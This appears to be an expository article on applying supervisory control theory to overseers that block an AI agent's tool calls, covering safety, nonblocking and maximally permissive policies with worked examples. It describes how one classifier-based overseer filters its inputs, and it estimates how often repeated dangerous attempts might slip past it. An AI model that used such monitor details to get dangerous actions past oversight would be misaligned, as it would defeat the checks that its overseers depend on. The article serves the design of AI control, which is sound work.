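# How permissive can an external overseer of an AI agent be while still guaranteeing safety?

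## What does it mean for an overseer to be safe and as permissive as possible?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It reads a request, proposes an action such as running a command or sending a message, receives the result and proposes the next action. Developers often place a component called an overseer between the agent and its tools. The overseer sees part of the agent's behaviour and can block some of its actions before they take effect.

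Overseers of this kind are already in everyday use. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has run under one by default since August 2026 on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The overseer is a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each tool call that could do real damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Engineers remove the agent's own prose, which could persuade the classifier to allow a bad call, and the tools' outputs, which could contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

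An overseer can fail by letting harm through or by stopping harmless work. Ideally, it would block only what it must to guarantee safety. This ideal is well defined only if there is one policy that guarantees safety and also allows everything that any other safe policy would allow. Control engineers began asking whether such a policy exists in the 1980s, with factories in mind, and their terms apply to agents with few changes.

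### A theory made for factories

By 1980 control theory had well-established methods for systems described by differential equations, used mainly in the process industries and space programmes. These methods mostly did not cover systems that change in jumps, such as assembly lines, traffic and databases. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that engineers handled such systems by simulation and trial and error, often without clearly separating the controller from what it controlled.

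*Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1982), a two-page conference paper, presented a first version of a general theory. According to Wonham and colleagues, the response ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought the mathematics trivial, while control engineers thought it impractical. One reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata, the diagrams of states and arrows used in the theory's computations, "have no place in control engineering". A third journal finally accepted the full paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987), which became the standard reference. In 1988 two groups, one including Wonham, published the extension to overseers that see only some of the events.

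Control theorists call the overseer a supervisor and the system it oversees the plant. They chose "supervisor" because the overseer can only prevent things from happening, whereas a controller, in the usual sense, makes them happen.

### Events, sequences and records

The model starts from a finite list of events. An event is a single step that matters to the rules, such as the agent running a test, a tool returning an error, or a human approving a request. The basic model includes the order of events but not their timing or probabilities. A run of the agent up to some moment is a sequence of events. The set of all sequences that could physically happen is called a language, written *L*. (The term comes from formal language theory and is unrelated to language models.) *L* contains the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened yet. If *L* contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning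 of that sequence, since the agent must have passed through each one.

Events that the overseer can block are called controllable, and the rest are uncontrollable. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, gives machine breakdowns and lost data packets as examples of uncontrollable events. For language model agents, *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) treats the agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and outside incidents as uncontrollable.

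Events are also either observable, meaning that they appear in the overseer's record, or unobservable. This distinction is independent of the previous one. An overseer may be able to block an event it cannot see, for instance by revoking a password in advance, and it may see an event it cannot block.

*P*(*w*) is the record that a sequence *w* leaves. In the simplest case, this is *w* with the unobservable events deleted. Two different sequences with the same record are look-alike histories, like the two ways the agent might have obtained "job abc123". A blocking policy *B* maps each record to the set of events that may happen next, which must always include the uncontrollable events. Because the record is its only input, the policy must allow the same events after look-alike histories, even when one is harmless and the other is one step from disaster.

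Under a policy *B*, only part of *L* can still happen. *L*(*B*) is the usual name for that part, the allowed behaviour. The definition, which *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates in its current form, builds it up one event at a time:

- The empty sequence belongs to *L*(*B*).
- A sequence *w* followed by an event *e* belongs to *L*(*B*) exactly when *w* belongs to *L*(*B*), the longer sequence *we* belongs to *L*, and *e* is in *B*(*P*(*w*)).

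In this model, a blocked event does not occur. A language model agent also receives the refusal as an error message and may propose again, but refused proposals do not change which sequences of events can occur.

### Safety as a guarantee over every sequence

The rules of the task divide *L* into a set *K* of legal sequences and a set of forbidden ones. A policy is safe when *L*(*B*) is a subset of *K*, so that no forbidden sequence can occur under it, whatever the agent proposes or the environment does.

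This is a much stronger demand than a low rate of accidents. The set *L* contains everything the agent could do, including what it would do with an attacker's instructions in its context, so a safe policy needs no assumption about the agent's intentions. Gu and Zhu contrast their guarantee, which holds for every sequence of proposals and environment moves, with an earlier method that bounds the risk in expectation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of guardrails for tool-using agents, likewise distinguishes enforcement on every stream of actions from a bound on average risk under stated probabilities.

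The classifier in Claude Code provides only average-case safety. Anthropic tested it with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An agent can keep trying, however, and Claude Code falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three succeeded would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. This figure is a rough illustration, because the classifier may judge similar commands alike and a determined attacker may succeed more often. A policy that is safe in the theory's sense would reduce the chance to zero for any number of attempts, provided that *L* contains everything that can happen.

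### Leaving a way to finish

A safe policy can still prevent the agent from finishing its task. Ramadge and Wonham therefore mark some sequences as completed tasks and also require the policy to be nonblocking, which means that the task can still be finished from every situation that can arise under the policy. The name is misleading, because a nonblocking policy may block many actions.

Suppose an agent has a budget of ten paid searches and needs one at the very end to verify its answer. A policy that enforces only the budget is safe but blocking, because the agent can use all ten searches early and then have no permitted way to finish. A nonblocking policy would reserve one search for the verification. The same gap appears in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems that block unsafe individual actions do not automatically ensure that the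 task ends safely.

The usefulness of the nonblocking condition depends on what the designer counts as finished. Gu and Zhu count a task as finished even if the agent stops without acting or hands the task to a human. That is a sensible choice for safety, but an overseer could then meet the condition while sending most of the work back to people. The condition also guarantees only that a way to finish exists, and the agent may never take it.

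### Why blocking everything is no answer

Wonham and colleagues point out that an overseer can often solve the safety problem trivially by always blocking every controllable event. They give this as the reason the theory also requires the controlled behaviour to be as rich as possible.

For some kinds of overseer, the trivial solution of blocking everything always works. The computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he observed that ruling out more executions never violates a safety rule. At the extreme, the monitor can rule out all of them, and the only drawback is lost usefulness.

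An overseer that faces uncontrollable events has no such fallback. Gu and Zhu study an agent that prepares a software update and releases it to production. Their rules forbid a release from going live during a freeze, a period in which an incident has suspended all releases. In one version of the system, a rollout completes by itself once it has started. If the overseer allows the start and an incident then triggers a freeze, the rollout still finishes and the release goes live during the freeze. The agent does not propose the incident or the rollout's completion, and the overseer cannot refuse them. Blocking everything after the rollout starts would not prevent the violation, so the overseer has to refuse the start.

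If the overseer took charge only after the rollout had begun, no policy at all would be safe. The reason is general and follows from the definitions. Every blocking policy must allow the uncontrollable events, so every sequence that can occur when the overseer blocks everything can also occur under any other policy. If blocking everything is unsafe, every policy is unsafe. Read the other way round, this gives a simple test: a safe policy exists exactly when blocking everything from the start is safe. (A policy that is both safe and nonblocking is harder to come by, and the test does not settle whether one exists.)

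### Comparing policies

So the useful question is how far above this minimum a policy can go. The theory compares policies by set inclusion. Policy *B* is at least as permissive as policy *C* when *L*(*B*) contains every sequence in *L*(*C*), and strictly more permissive when *L*(*B*) also contains sequences that are not in *L*(*C*).

Many pairs of policies can't be ranked by inclusion. If one policy allows a million sequences and another allows only three, but one of the three is missing from the million, then neither policy is more permissive than the other. Counting sequences, or weighting them by usefulness, would rank every pair, but someone would have to choose the weights, which inclusion doesn't require. Mathematicians call inclusion a partial order because it is a ranking in which some pairs may be incomparable.

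A small case shows what can go wrong. Take an agent that can perform action *a* or action *b* or neither, and then stops. Four behaviours are of interest, with the more permissive ones higher up:

```
        {nothing, a, b}
         /           \
 {nothing, a}    {nothing, b}
         \           /
          {nothing}
```

If safe policies exist for all four, the top one is the most permissive policy, meaning that it is safe and allows everything that any other safe policy allows. If safe policies exist for only the lower three, each of the two in the middle is a maximal policy, meaning a safe policy that no other safe policy strictly extends. Neither is the most permissive, since each lacks something the other allows, so the designer has to choose between *a* and *b*.

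Under the second supposition, the top set still contains only legal sequences, because *a* and *b* are both legal. But there may be no blocking policy that produces this set, because any policy that lets both *a* and *b* through also lets through something forbidden. Whether this can happen depends on what the overseer can see.

There can be several maximal policies, but at most one most permissive policy, if policies with the same behaviour count as one. Two policies that each allow everything the other allows have the same *L*(*B*), even if they answer differently on records that never arise. Control theorists call the most permissive behaviour supremal, but they use "maximally permissive" in different senses. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) requires a maximally permissive supervisor to allow everything that any competing supervisor allows,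 which makes it most permissive in our terms. *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, by Yin and Lafortune, requires only that no safe supervisor is strictly more permissive, which makes it maximal in our terms.

Ramadge and Wonham combine the three demands in an example. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, with some one-way doors for the cat and others for the mouse. The overseer can shut every door except one of the cat's. The two animals must never be in the same room (safety), it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms (nonblocking), and within those limits they should have as much freedom of movement as possible. While both animals are at home, either may leave. If the cat leaves first, the overseer shuts the mouse in and lets the cat move freely through the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the overseer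 shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only the rooms from which it can get home. When the overseer sees every move, as it does here, a most permissive policy exists whenever any safe and nonblocking policy does.

### The read-and-send example

A smaller example illustrates the harder case, in which the overseer has only a partial view. It adapts a rule Schneider used to explain monitors, that no program may send a message after reading a file. Schneider's monitor sees both reads and sends, but the overseer in this example cannot see reads.

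An agent can read a secret (event *r*) and send a message to the outside (event *s*), each at most once. The overseer can prevent *r* by withholding the credential the agent needs, but if it grants the credential, it gets no log of whether or when the agent used it. So *r* is controllable but unobservable. The overseer can see and block *s*, so *s* is controllable and observable. Sending after reading is forbidden because the message might contain the secret, but reading after sending is harmless.

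Five sequences are possible:

| What happens | The overseer's record | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | empty | yes |
| *r* | empty | yes |
| *s* | *s* | yes |
| *r*, then *s* | *s* | no |
| *s*, then *r* | *s* | yes |

The example has no uncontrollable events, so disabling every event is safe. The agent may stop at any point and count as finished, so every policy is nonblocking. That leaves only safety and permissiveness to consider.

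The difficulty is in the middle column. An agent that has done nothing and an agent that has just read the secret both leave an empty record, so they are look-alike histories. Only the first agent could legally send a message, but the policy must either allow messages from both or block them from both.

Only two records can arise, so the overseer has just three yes-or-no decisions to make. While the record is empty, it chooses whether to grant the credential and whether to let a message through. After it has seen a message, it chooses whether to grant the credential from then on. That makes eight policies, few enough to check by hand.

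## Why is there one most permissive policy when the overseer sees everything?

The read-and-send example becomes easy if the overseer can see reads. Suppose the service that issues the credential also logs each use of it. Every event is now observable, the record is the sequence itself, and no two histories look alike. The overseer can therefore answer differently after each one:

- At the start, it grants the credential and lets a message through.
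- After a read, it blocks messages.
- After a message, it still grants the credential.

This policy allows all four legal sequences and blocks the forbidden one. No safe policy can allow more, so this one is the most permissive.

The example is unusually simple because the overseer can block every event. When some events are uncontrollable, there may be no policy that allows exactly the legal sequences. For example, in the release system whose rollouts complete by themselves, it is still legal for a rollout to start and a freeze to follow, but the overseer cannot allow this sequence and also prevent the rollout from completing.

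### Controllable behaviours

A behaviour is a set *M* of sequences that contains the empty sequence and every beginning of each of its members. *M* is controllable if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. That is, if *w* is in *M*, *u* is an uncontrollable event and *wu* is in *L*, then *wu* is also in *M*. The condition puts no limit on controllable events, since the overseer can block those.

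Ramadge and Wonham show that, when the overseer sees everything, the controllable behaviours are exactly the ones that some blocking policy produces. Every policy *B* allows all uncontrollable events, so none of them can lead out of *L*(*B*), which means *L*(*B*) is controllable. Conversely, given a controllable behaviour *M*, let *B* be the policy that, after each sequence *w* in *M*, allows all uncontrollable events and each controllable event *e* for which *we* is still in *M*. The allowed controllable events can't lead out of *M* by definition, and the uncontrollable ones can't because *M* is controllable. The policy also blocks no sequence in *M*, so *L*(*B*) = *M*.

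Finding a most permissive safe policy therefore means finding the largest controllable behaviour inside the legal set *K*. Ramadge and Wonham made this reduction in their 1987 paper. The only remaining question is whether a largest one exists.

### The union argument

The union of two controllable behaviours inside *K* is also controllable and inside *K*. To prove this, let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the two behaviours and *M* their union. Take any sequence *w* in *M* and any uncontrollable event *u* that can follow it. The sequence *w* belongs to at least one of the two behaviours, say *M*₁. Since *M*₁ is controllable, *wu* is in *M*₁ and therefore in *M*, so *M* is controllable. *M* is also inside *K* because *M*₁ and *M*₂ both are.

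The same reasoning works for any number of behaviours, even infinitely many, so the union of all the controllable behaviours inside *K* is itself controllable and legal. If at least one safe policy exists, this union is the behaviour of the most permissive one. There can be no second maximal policy, because the union contains every other controllable, legal behaviour.

The same argument holds when we add the nonblocking condition. If *w* is in *M*₁ and *M*₁ contains a way to finish from *w*, the union contains it too. Wonham and colleagues describe the existence of this unique largest element as the crucial fact in the early theory. Ramadge and Wonham point out that it also gives a designer one natural solution to look for, instead of many incomparable candidates to search through.

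The union argument doesn't rely on the overseer seeing everything, but the step from a behaviour back to a policy does. In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) describe a coffee machine with two permitted recipes: one round of grinding followed by two of brewing, or two of grinding followed by three of brewing. One policy could enforce the first recipe and another the second. The union of their behaviours permits both recipes and leaves the choice to the machine. After two rounds of brewing, the overseer should let the machine pour the coffee if it ground the beans once, but require a third round of brewing if it ground them twice. An overseer that sees every event can tell which case it is in, while one that couldn't see the grinding would have to guess.

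### Where the result stops

Merging two safe, nonblocking policies so that an action goes through if *either* would allow it gives a policy that is also safe and nonblocking. Developers of agents more often require several checks to all approve an action. The combination is safe as long as one of the checks is, but Ramadge and Wonham note that two nonblocking policies can become blocking when combined this way. For instance, an agent may need a sign-off that it can request by email or through a ticket. If one check forbids the email and the other forbids the ticket, the agent can finish under either check alone but not under both.

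The result also depends on the nonblocking condition being weak, since it requires only that some way to finish remains. A designer might instead want a guarantee that the agent *will* finish, whatever it chooses to do. Suppose the agent can rerun a test as often as it likes before it reports. A limit of ten reruns forces a report eventually, if the agent keeps acting, and so does any other finite limit. The union of all these policies has no limit, so it allows the agent to rerun the test forever. Any limit can be raised by one, so there is no maximal policy in this example, and therefore no most permissive one.

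Computer scientists met this difficulty in their own version of the problem, in which a program plays a game against its environment. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt found in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* that the overseer's problem is also such a game, but a cooperative one. The system is assumed to finish eventually as long as it can, so the overseer only has to make sure that finishing remains possible. This assumption allows a most permissive solution, which standard games of the same family do not always have. The assumption is usually reasonable for a factory machine. A language model agent can get stuck in a loop, so a developer may want to limit retries anyway, and will have to choose how many to allow.

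Ramadge and Wonham warn that there may be no best solution once the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. For example, an account might be able to cover either of two payments but not both. If the payments happen one at a time, the overseer can permit both at first and block the other as soon as it sees one. If both can take effect at once, the overseer must decide in advance which one to permit, so there are two maximal policies. The release system below avoids this problem because its overseer handles actions one at a time.

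The argument also holds for an overseer that can force some events as well as block others. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) proves the same closure under unions for this more powerful overseer.

### Finding the policy by removing states

The union argument proves that a largest behaviour exists but gives no practical way to find it, since there may be infinitely many behaviours to unite. *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1987) gives a method that starts with all legal behaviour, removes whatever the overseer cannot keep within the set that remains, and repeats until nothing changes. When finite diagrams describe both the system and the rules, this takes finitely many rounds.

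The computation works on states instead of sequences. Two histories share a state if the same things can happen, and the same rules apply, from then on. In the read-and-send example, the diagram needs one state for "has read the secret" and another for "has sent a message". An overseer that sees every event always knows the current state, so the policy can be a table with one row per state. In the form that Gu and Zhu use for agents, the procedure runs as follows:

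1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this step until it removes nothing more, because each removal can expose another state.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a finished task.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither step 2 nor step 3 removes anything.

The resulting policy allows a controllable event exactly when it leads to a remaining state. Step 2 has to be repeated after step 3 because step 3 may remove a dead end that an uncontrollable event can still reach from a remaining state.

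This policy is safe and nonblocking because no forbidden state remains, no uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining states, and the agent can finish its task from each of them. It is also the most permissive such policy, because each step of the construction removes only states that every safe and nonblocking policy must avoid. No such policy can let the agent reach a forbidden state, or a state from which an uncontrollable event leads to one already removed, since the policy could not stop that event. Nor can it let the agent reach a state from which every path to a finished task runs through removed states, because it would then have to let the agent enter one of them or leave it unable to finish.

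If the starting state remains when the procedure ends, the procedure has found the most permissive policy. If the procedure removes the starting state, no policy is both safe and nonblocking, and the designer has to change the rules, the tools or the definition of a finished task.

Engineers can compute this policy with existing software. Teaching material from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source engineering tools, lists safety, controllability, nonblocking and maximal permissiveness as the four guarantees of automatic synthesis. The synthesis happens before the agent runs, so during a run the overseer only looks up the current state in its table.

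### The release agent

Gu and Zhu apply the procedure to their agent that prepares and releases software. They model it as a Petri net, a diagram of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which change where the marks are. A transition can fire only if its input places hold the marks it needs. Firing removes those marks and puts marks in the output places. The state of the system is how the marks are distributed over the places.

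A mark suits this purpose because the agent can use it up. The human reviewer's approval puts one mark in a place, and starting a rollout uses up that mark, so the agent cannot use one approval for two rollouts. If the overseer can block the steps that use up marks, one such place is enough to enforce a counting rule such as "no more rollouts than approvals", without a search through states. The rule about freezes needs the full procedure because an incident can start a freeze at any moment, and the overseer cannot prevent incidents.

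The net has 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent plans a patch, then runs tests and a security scan in either order. If the patch passes, the agent asks for a review, and a human approves or rejects it. The agent can start a rollout if it has an approval, the release schedule has an open slot and no freeze is in force. A state is forbidden if a release has gone live during a freeze. A run counts as finished when a release has gone live legally, when the patch has failed the checks or the review, or when someone has aborted the rollout.

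Gu and Zhu ran the procedure on five versions of this system. In the first three, they assumed that the overseer can stop a rollout from completing. In the last two, a rollout that has started completes without needing approval, as it does on their deployment infrastructure.

| Version | Reachable states | Left after steps 1 and 2 | Left at the end | Reached under the policy | Can a release go live? |
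|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer can stop completion; no abort, freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort step | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort step and freezes that can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| Abort step, freezes can end, completion uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| The same, with a separate publishing step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

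The version without an abort step shows why the procedure has to return to step 2 after step 3. Step 1 removes the single forbidden state. Step 3 then removes two states in which a permanent freeze keeps the agent from finishing. In one, the agent has a rollout in progress that the overseer must hold back for good, and in the other, it holds an unused approval. Because an incident can start a freeze, step 2 must also remove the same two situations without a freeze, which leaves 22 states. To keep the agent out of the removed states, the overseer has to block the approval itself. With an abort step, the states with a rollout in progress can be kept. The states with an unused approval can be kept only when freezes can end, since the agent can then wait.

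These three versions depend on an assumption that is false for this infrastructure. In the third, the policy lets rollouts start on the assumption that it can stop any that would complete during a freeze. If the infrastructure completes them anyway, a release can go live during a freeze even though the proof about the model is correct.

### Why a publishing step makes the difference

If completion is uncontrollable, no safe policy, nonblocking or otherwise, ever allows a deployment. Step 2 removes the state with a rollout in progress during a freeze. It then removes the state with a rollout in progress and no freeze, because an incident leads from that state to the one already removed. The overseer must therefore refuse every start. The abort step does not help, because the overseer can permit an abort but cannot ensure that it happens before completion.

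Since an approval is now useless, step 3 removes the states in which the agent holds one. The remaining policy avoids those states by blocking the reviewer's approval. That is a strange thing for an overseer to control, so Gu and Zhu also try the more realistic assumption that the overseer cannot block the human's decision or the test verdict. The removals then continue back to the start of the workflow. The state with a pending review is removed because the reviewer might approve, the state before it is removed because asking for a review is the only way forward, and so on. Only six states remain, and in all of them the run is already over. No policy is therefore both safe and nonblocking. Refusing every rollout is still safe, but it can leave the agent holding an approval it can never use.

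If the designer gave the agent a way to abandon the task at the outset, the starting state would survive and a safe and nonblocking policy would exist, but the agent still could not deploy anything. A designer who checks only whether such a policy exists could miss this, which is why the last column of the table is useful.

The repair is to split the rollout into two steps. Completion now only puts the release in a staging area, and a separate publishing step, which the overseer can refuse, makes it live. The run has sixteen stages, each with or without a freeze, which gives the 32 reachable states. In the two forbidden states, a release went live during a freeze that is either still in force or has since ended. The procedure removes these two and then stops, because the only way into them is to publish during a freeze, which the overseer can refuse, and every other state has a way to finish.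 A staged release waits for any freeze to end, which may take a long time because the overseer can't end it. The result also holds when the overseer cannot block the review or the test verdict.

This policy allows everything the net makes possible except publishing during a freeze. Without the publishing step, the most permissive policy had to refuse every rollout, including the great majority that would never have run into an incident. The agent and the rule about freezes are the same in both cases, but the overseer can now intervene after the rollout has started, at the last moment before the harm.

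If the overseer gains the power to block one more event, it keeps every policy it had before, so the most permissive behaviour can only grow or stay the same. Likewise, Gu and Zhu note that treating more events as uncontrollable removes safe policies and adds none. Extra control is most valuable just before an irreversible step, because without it the overseer has to refuse some earlier step that is usually harmless. In the release system, the first states the procedure removes after the forbidden ones are those with a rollout in progress, which shows that the extra control should be added there.

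## Why can there be several maximal policies when the overseer's view is partial?

If the service that issues the credential keeps no log, the read-and-send example has no single best policy. The overseer makes three yes-or-no decisions, which allow eight policies, and the table shows what can happen under each. The first two rows cover two policies each, because the last decision never comes up if the overseer blocks every message.

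| Credential, record empty | Message, record empty | Credential, after a message | What can happen | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| withhold | block | either | nothing | yes |
| grant | block | either | nothing, *r* | yes |
| withhold | allow | withhold | nothing, *s* | yes |
| withhold | allow | grant | nothing, *s*, *sr* | yes |
| grant | allow | withhold | nothing, *r*, *s*, *rs* | no |
| grant | allow | grant | all five sequences | no |

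The last two rows are unsafe for the same reason: the agent can read the secret, which leaves the record empty, and then send.

Two of the safe policies are maximal. The read-only policy grants the credential and blocks every message. The send-first policy withholds the credential until it observes a message, then grants it. Only the read-only policy allows *r*, and only the send-first policy allows *s*, so neither contains the other. There is no most permissive safe policy, because it would have to allow both *r* and *s*, and every policy that allows both is unsafe.

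The right choice depends on the task. The read-only policy suits an agent that analyses confidential files and reports inside the company, while the send-first policy suits one that asks an outsider a question and then works on the files without further outside contact.

The send-first policy works because withholding the credential also gives the overseer information. If the agent cannot read, an empty record can only mean that nothing has happened. Once the overseer grants the credential, an empty record could also mean that the agent has read. Yin and Lafortune point out that, in general, allowing more events can add uncertainty, which forces the overseer to be more cautious later.

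### Observable behaviours

When the overseer sees everything, it can enforce exactly the controllable behaviours. A partial view adds a second condition, called observability. (The word describes a whole behaviour here, not a single event.) A behaviour *M* is observable if the following holds for all look-alike histories *w* and *w*′ in *M* and every event *e*:

- If *we* is in *M* and *w*′*e* is in *L*, then *w*′*e* is in *M*.

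If *M* permits an event after one history, it also permits the event after every look-alike history in which the event could occur. The overseer therefore never has to tell look-alike histories apart to decide what to block.

The legal set in the example (nothing, *r*, *s* and *sr*) is not observable. Sending is legal after doing nothing but possible and illegal after reading, and the overseer can't tell those two histories apart. Schmidt explains in the lecture slides *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems* that without observability, the overseer would have to both enable and disable the same event after the same record.

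A behaviour can be observable even if the overseer sees very little. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* gives a small example in which one of two hidden events occurs, followed by a visible one. The overseer can't tell which hidden event occurred, but it doesn't need to distinguish them because the visible event is legal after either.

The main theorem states that some blocking policy produces exactly the behaviour *M* if and only if *M* is controllable and observable. Feng Lin and Wonham solved the problem of when such a policy exists in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues studied the same problem in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* (1988) and illustrated their results with communication protocols.

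One direction holds because what a policy allows depends only on the record. Suppose *M* = *L*(*B*) for some policy *B*. *M* is controllable, as before, because *B* allows every uncontrollable event. To see that *M* is observable, take look-alike histories *w* and *w*′ in *M*, and suppose that *we* is in *M* and *w*′*e* is in *L*. Then *e* is in *B*(*P*(*w*)), which equals *B*(*P*(*w*′)), so *B* also allows *e* after *w*′, and *w*′*e* is in *M*.

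For the other direction, suppose *M* is controllable and observable. After each record, let *B* allow all uncontrollable events and every event that *M* permits after at least one history with that record. This policy never blocks a sequence in *M*, and it never lets the agent leave *M*. To see the second point, suppose the agent has followed a history *w* in *M* and *B* allows a possible next event *e*. If *e* is uncontrollable, the sequence *we* is in *M* because *M* is controllable. Otherwise, *M* permits *e* after some history with the same record as *w*, so *we* is in *M* because *M* is observable. Therefore *L*(*B*) = *M*.

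This construction is generous because it allows an event if even one history permits it. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* describes a cautious alternative, which blocks an event if it would leave *M* after even one history in *M* with that record. For a controllable and observable behaviour, both rules produce exactly *M*. For the legal set in the read-and-send example, however, the generous rule is unsafe because it allows both reading and sending while the record is empty. The cautious rule blocks sending because the agent might have read the secret. The resulting read-only policy is safe, but it excludes *s* and *sr*, which another safe policy allows.

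### Why the two policies cannot be combined

The behaviours of the read-only and send-first policies are each observable, but their union is the legal set, which is not. The union argument works for controllability because that condition concerns one history at a time, and every history in the union comes from a behaviour that already satisfies it. The argument fails for observability because that condition concerns pairs of histories, and a union can contain a pair that neither behaviour contains. Here, the new pair consists of the send-first policy's history in which nothing has happened yet and a message can follow, and the read-only policy's history in which the agent has read the secret.

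Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call observability "myopic" because checking one behaviour means comparing only the look-alike histories inside it and ignoring those that another behaviour would add.

Suppose two teams each write a safe policy, one the read-only policy and the other the send-first policy. If an action needs only one policy to allow it, the agent can read the credential under the first and send it under the second. If both policies must allow it, the result is safe, and Su notes that the intersection of two observable behaviours is always observable. But in this case the intersection contains only the empty sequence, so the agent can do nothing, because the read-only policy blocks sending the message and the send-first policy blocks reading the credential.

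### How many maximal policies there can be

The number of maximal policies grows at least exponentially with the number of such conflicts. In one example, there are *n* secrets, each with its own credential and its own outside recipient who must not learn it. The agent can read each secret once and write to each recipient once. It is forbidden only from writing to a recipient after reading the secret that recipient must not learn. The overseer sees every message but none of the reads.

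The overseer can choose either the read-only or the send-first policy for each secret independently, which gives 2ⁿ combinations for n secrets. Each combination is safe, because any violation would involve a particular secret and its recipient, and the policy chosen for that pair rules it out. Any two different combinations are incomparable, because they differ on at least one secret. One lets the agent begin by reading that secret, the other lets it begin by writing to the secret's recipient, and neither allows both.

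Each combination is also maximal. Suppose a safe policy allowed everything that some combination allows and something more. The first extra event comes after a history *v* that the combination allows. It is either a message in a pair that the combination treats as read-only, or a read in a pair where the combination still requires a message first. Either way, the larger policy allows both the read and the message on the record *P*(*v*), because one is the extra event and the combination already allowed the other. Reading leaves the record unchanged, so the agent could read the secret, if it hasn't already, and then write to the recipient. This contradicts the assumption that the larger policy is safe.

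So there are at least 2ⁿ incomparable maximal policies, which is more than a million for twenty secrets. The actual number is much larger, because the overseer can treat one secret differently depending on messages about another. With two secrets, it can start with both pairs as send-first and choose how to treat the other pair after the first message. It has two options after each possible first message, which makes four policies. Three more policies start with one or both pairs as read-only, making seven in total.

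In general, let *a*(*n*) be the number of maximal policies for *n* secrets. If *k* pairs start as send-first, there are *k* possible first messages, and after each of them the remaining *k* − 1 pairs pose the same problem again. This gives

*a*(*n*) = 1 + Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *a*(*k* − 1)ᵏ, summed over *k* from 1 to *n*, with *a*(0) = 1,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of *n*, and the leading 1 counts the policy that treats every pair as read-only. The formula gives 359 maximal policies for three secrets and more than 16 billion for four.

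Ben Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin (1996) point out in *Centralized and Distributed Algorithms for On-Line Synthesis of Maximal Control Policies* that there can even be infinitely many maximal policies. We can get an example by adding a clock to the earlier case with a single secret, with ticks that appear in the overseer's record. For any number *k*, the overseer can follow the send-first policy until the *k*th tick and, if the agent has sent nothing by then, switch to the read-only policy. Each *k* gives a different maximal policy, although the diagram of the system has only a few states.

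Wonham and colleagues consider maximality little help in practice, because a designer would generally have no idea where a maximal policy lies among the possible ones. That seems too pessimistic, since Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one. Choosing between maximal policies is still a problem, however, because maximality alone gives no reason to prefer any of the 16 billion maximal policies to the rest.

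### Conflicts between two hidden events

In the read-and-send example, the overseer sees one of the two conflicting events, but in an example from Yin and Lafortune, it sees neither. After a visible event *a*, the system can perform either of two hidden events, *c*₁ and *c*₂, which the overseer can block. Each is harmless alone, but if the overseer enables both, the system can reach an illegal state before the overseer sees anything new. After seeing *a*, the overseer may therefore enable *c*₁ or *c*₂, but not both.

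For example, suppose an agent approves a customer's complaint (*a*) and should then either refund the customer's card (*c*₁) or give the same amount in store credit (*c*₂), but not both. If neither payment system reports back, the overseer has to choose one option in advance and block the other, even though the agent may know better which one the customer wants.

The power to force events doesn't remove such conflicts. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* describes a system that begins by taking one of two hidden routes. The overseer can't block anything, but it can force certain events, which prevents any alternative from happening at that moment. On each route it can force a visible event *f*. If it doesn't, something else may happen instead, which is harmless on the good route and forbidden on the bad one. The overseer has two maximal policies:

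- It can force the system onto the good route at the start and then leave it alone.
- It can leave the choice of route open and force *f* on both, which gives up the harmless alternative on the good route.

The paper's version of the latter policy also rules out the good route. That version is safe but not maximal, because the overseer can leave the good route open and still force *f* on both.

### Safe, maximal and most permissive policies

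Three claims about a given system are easy to confuse: that a safe policy exists, that a maximal policy exists, and that a most permissive policy exists. A partial view affects them very differently.

Whether a safe policy exists doesn't depend on the overseer's view. The test is still whether it is safe to block everything the overseer can from the start, which requires no information. Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* gives this test as a condition that doesn't depend on which events are observable: uncontrollable events alone must not be able to lead from the starting state to an illegal one.

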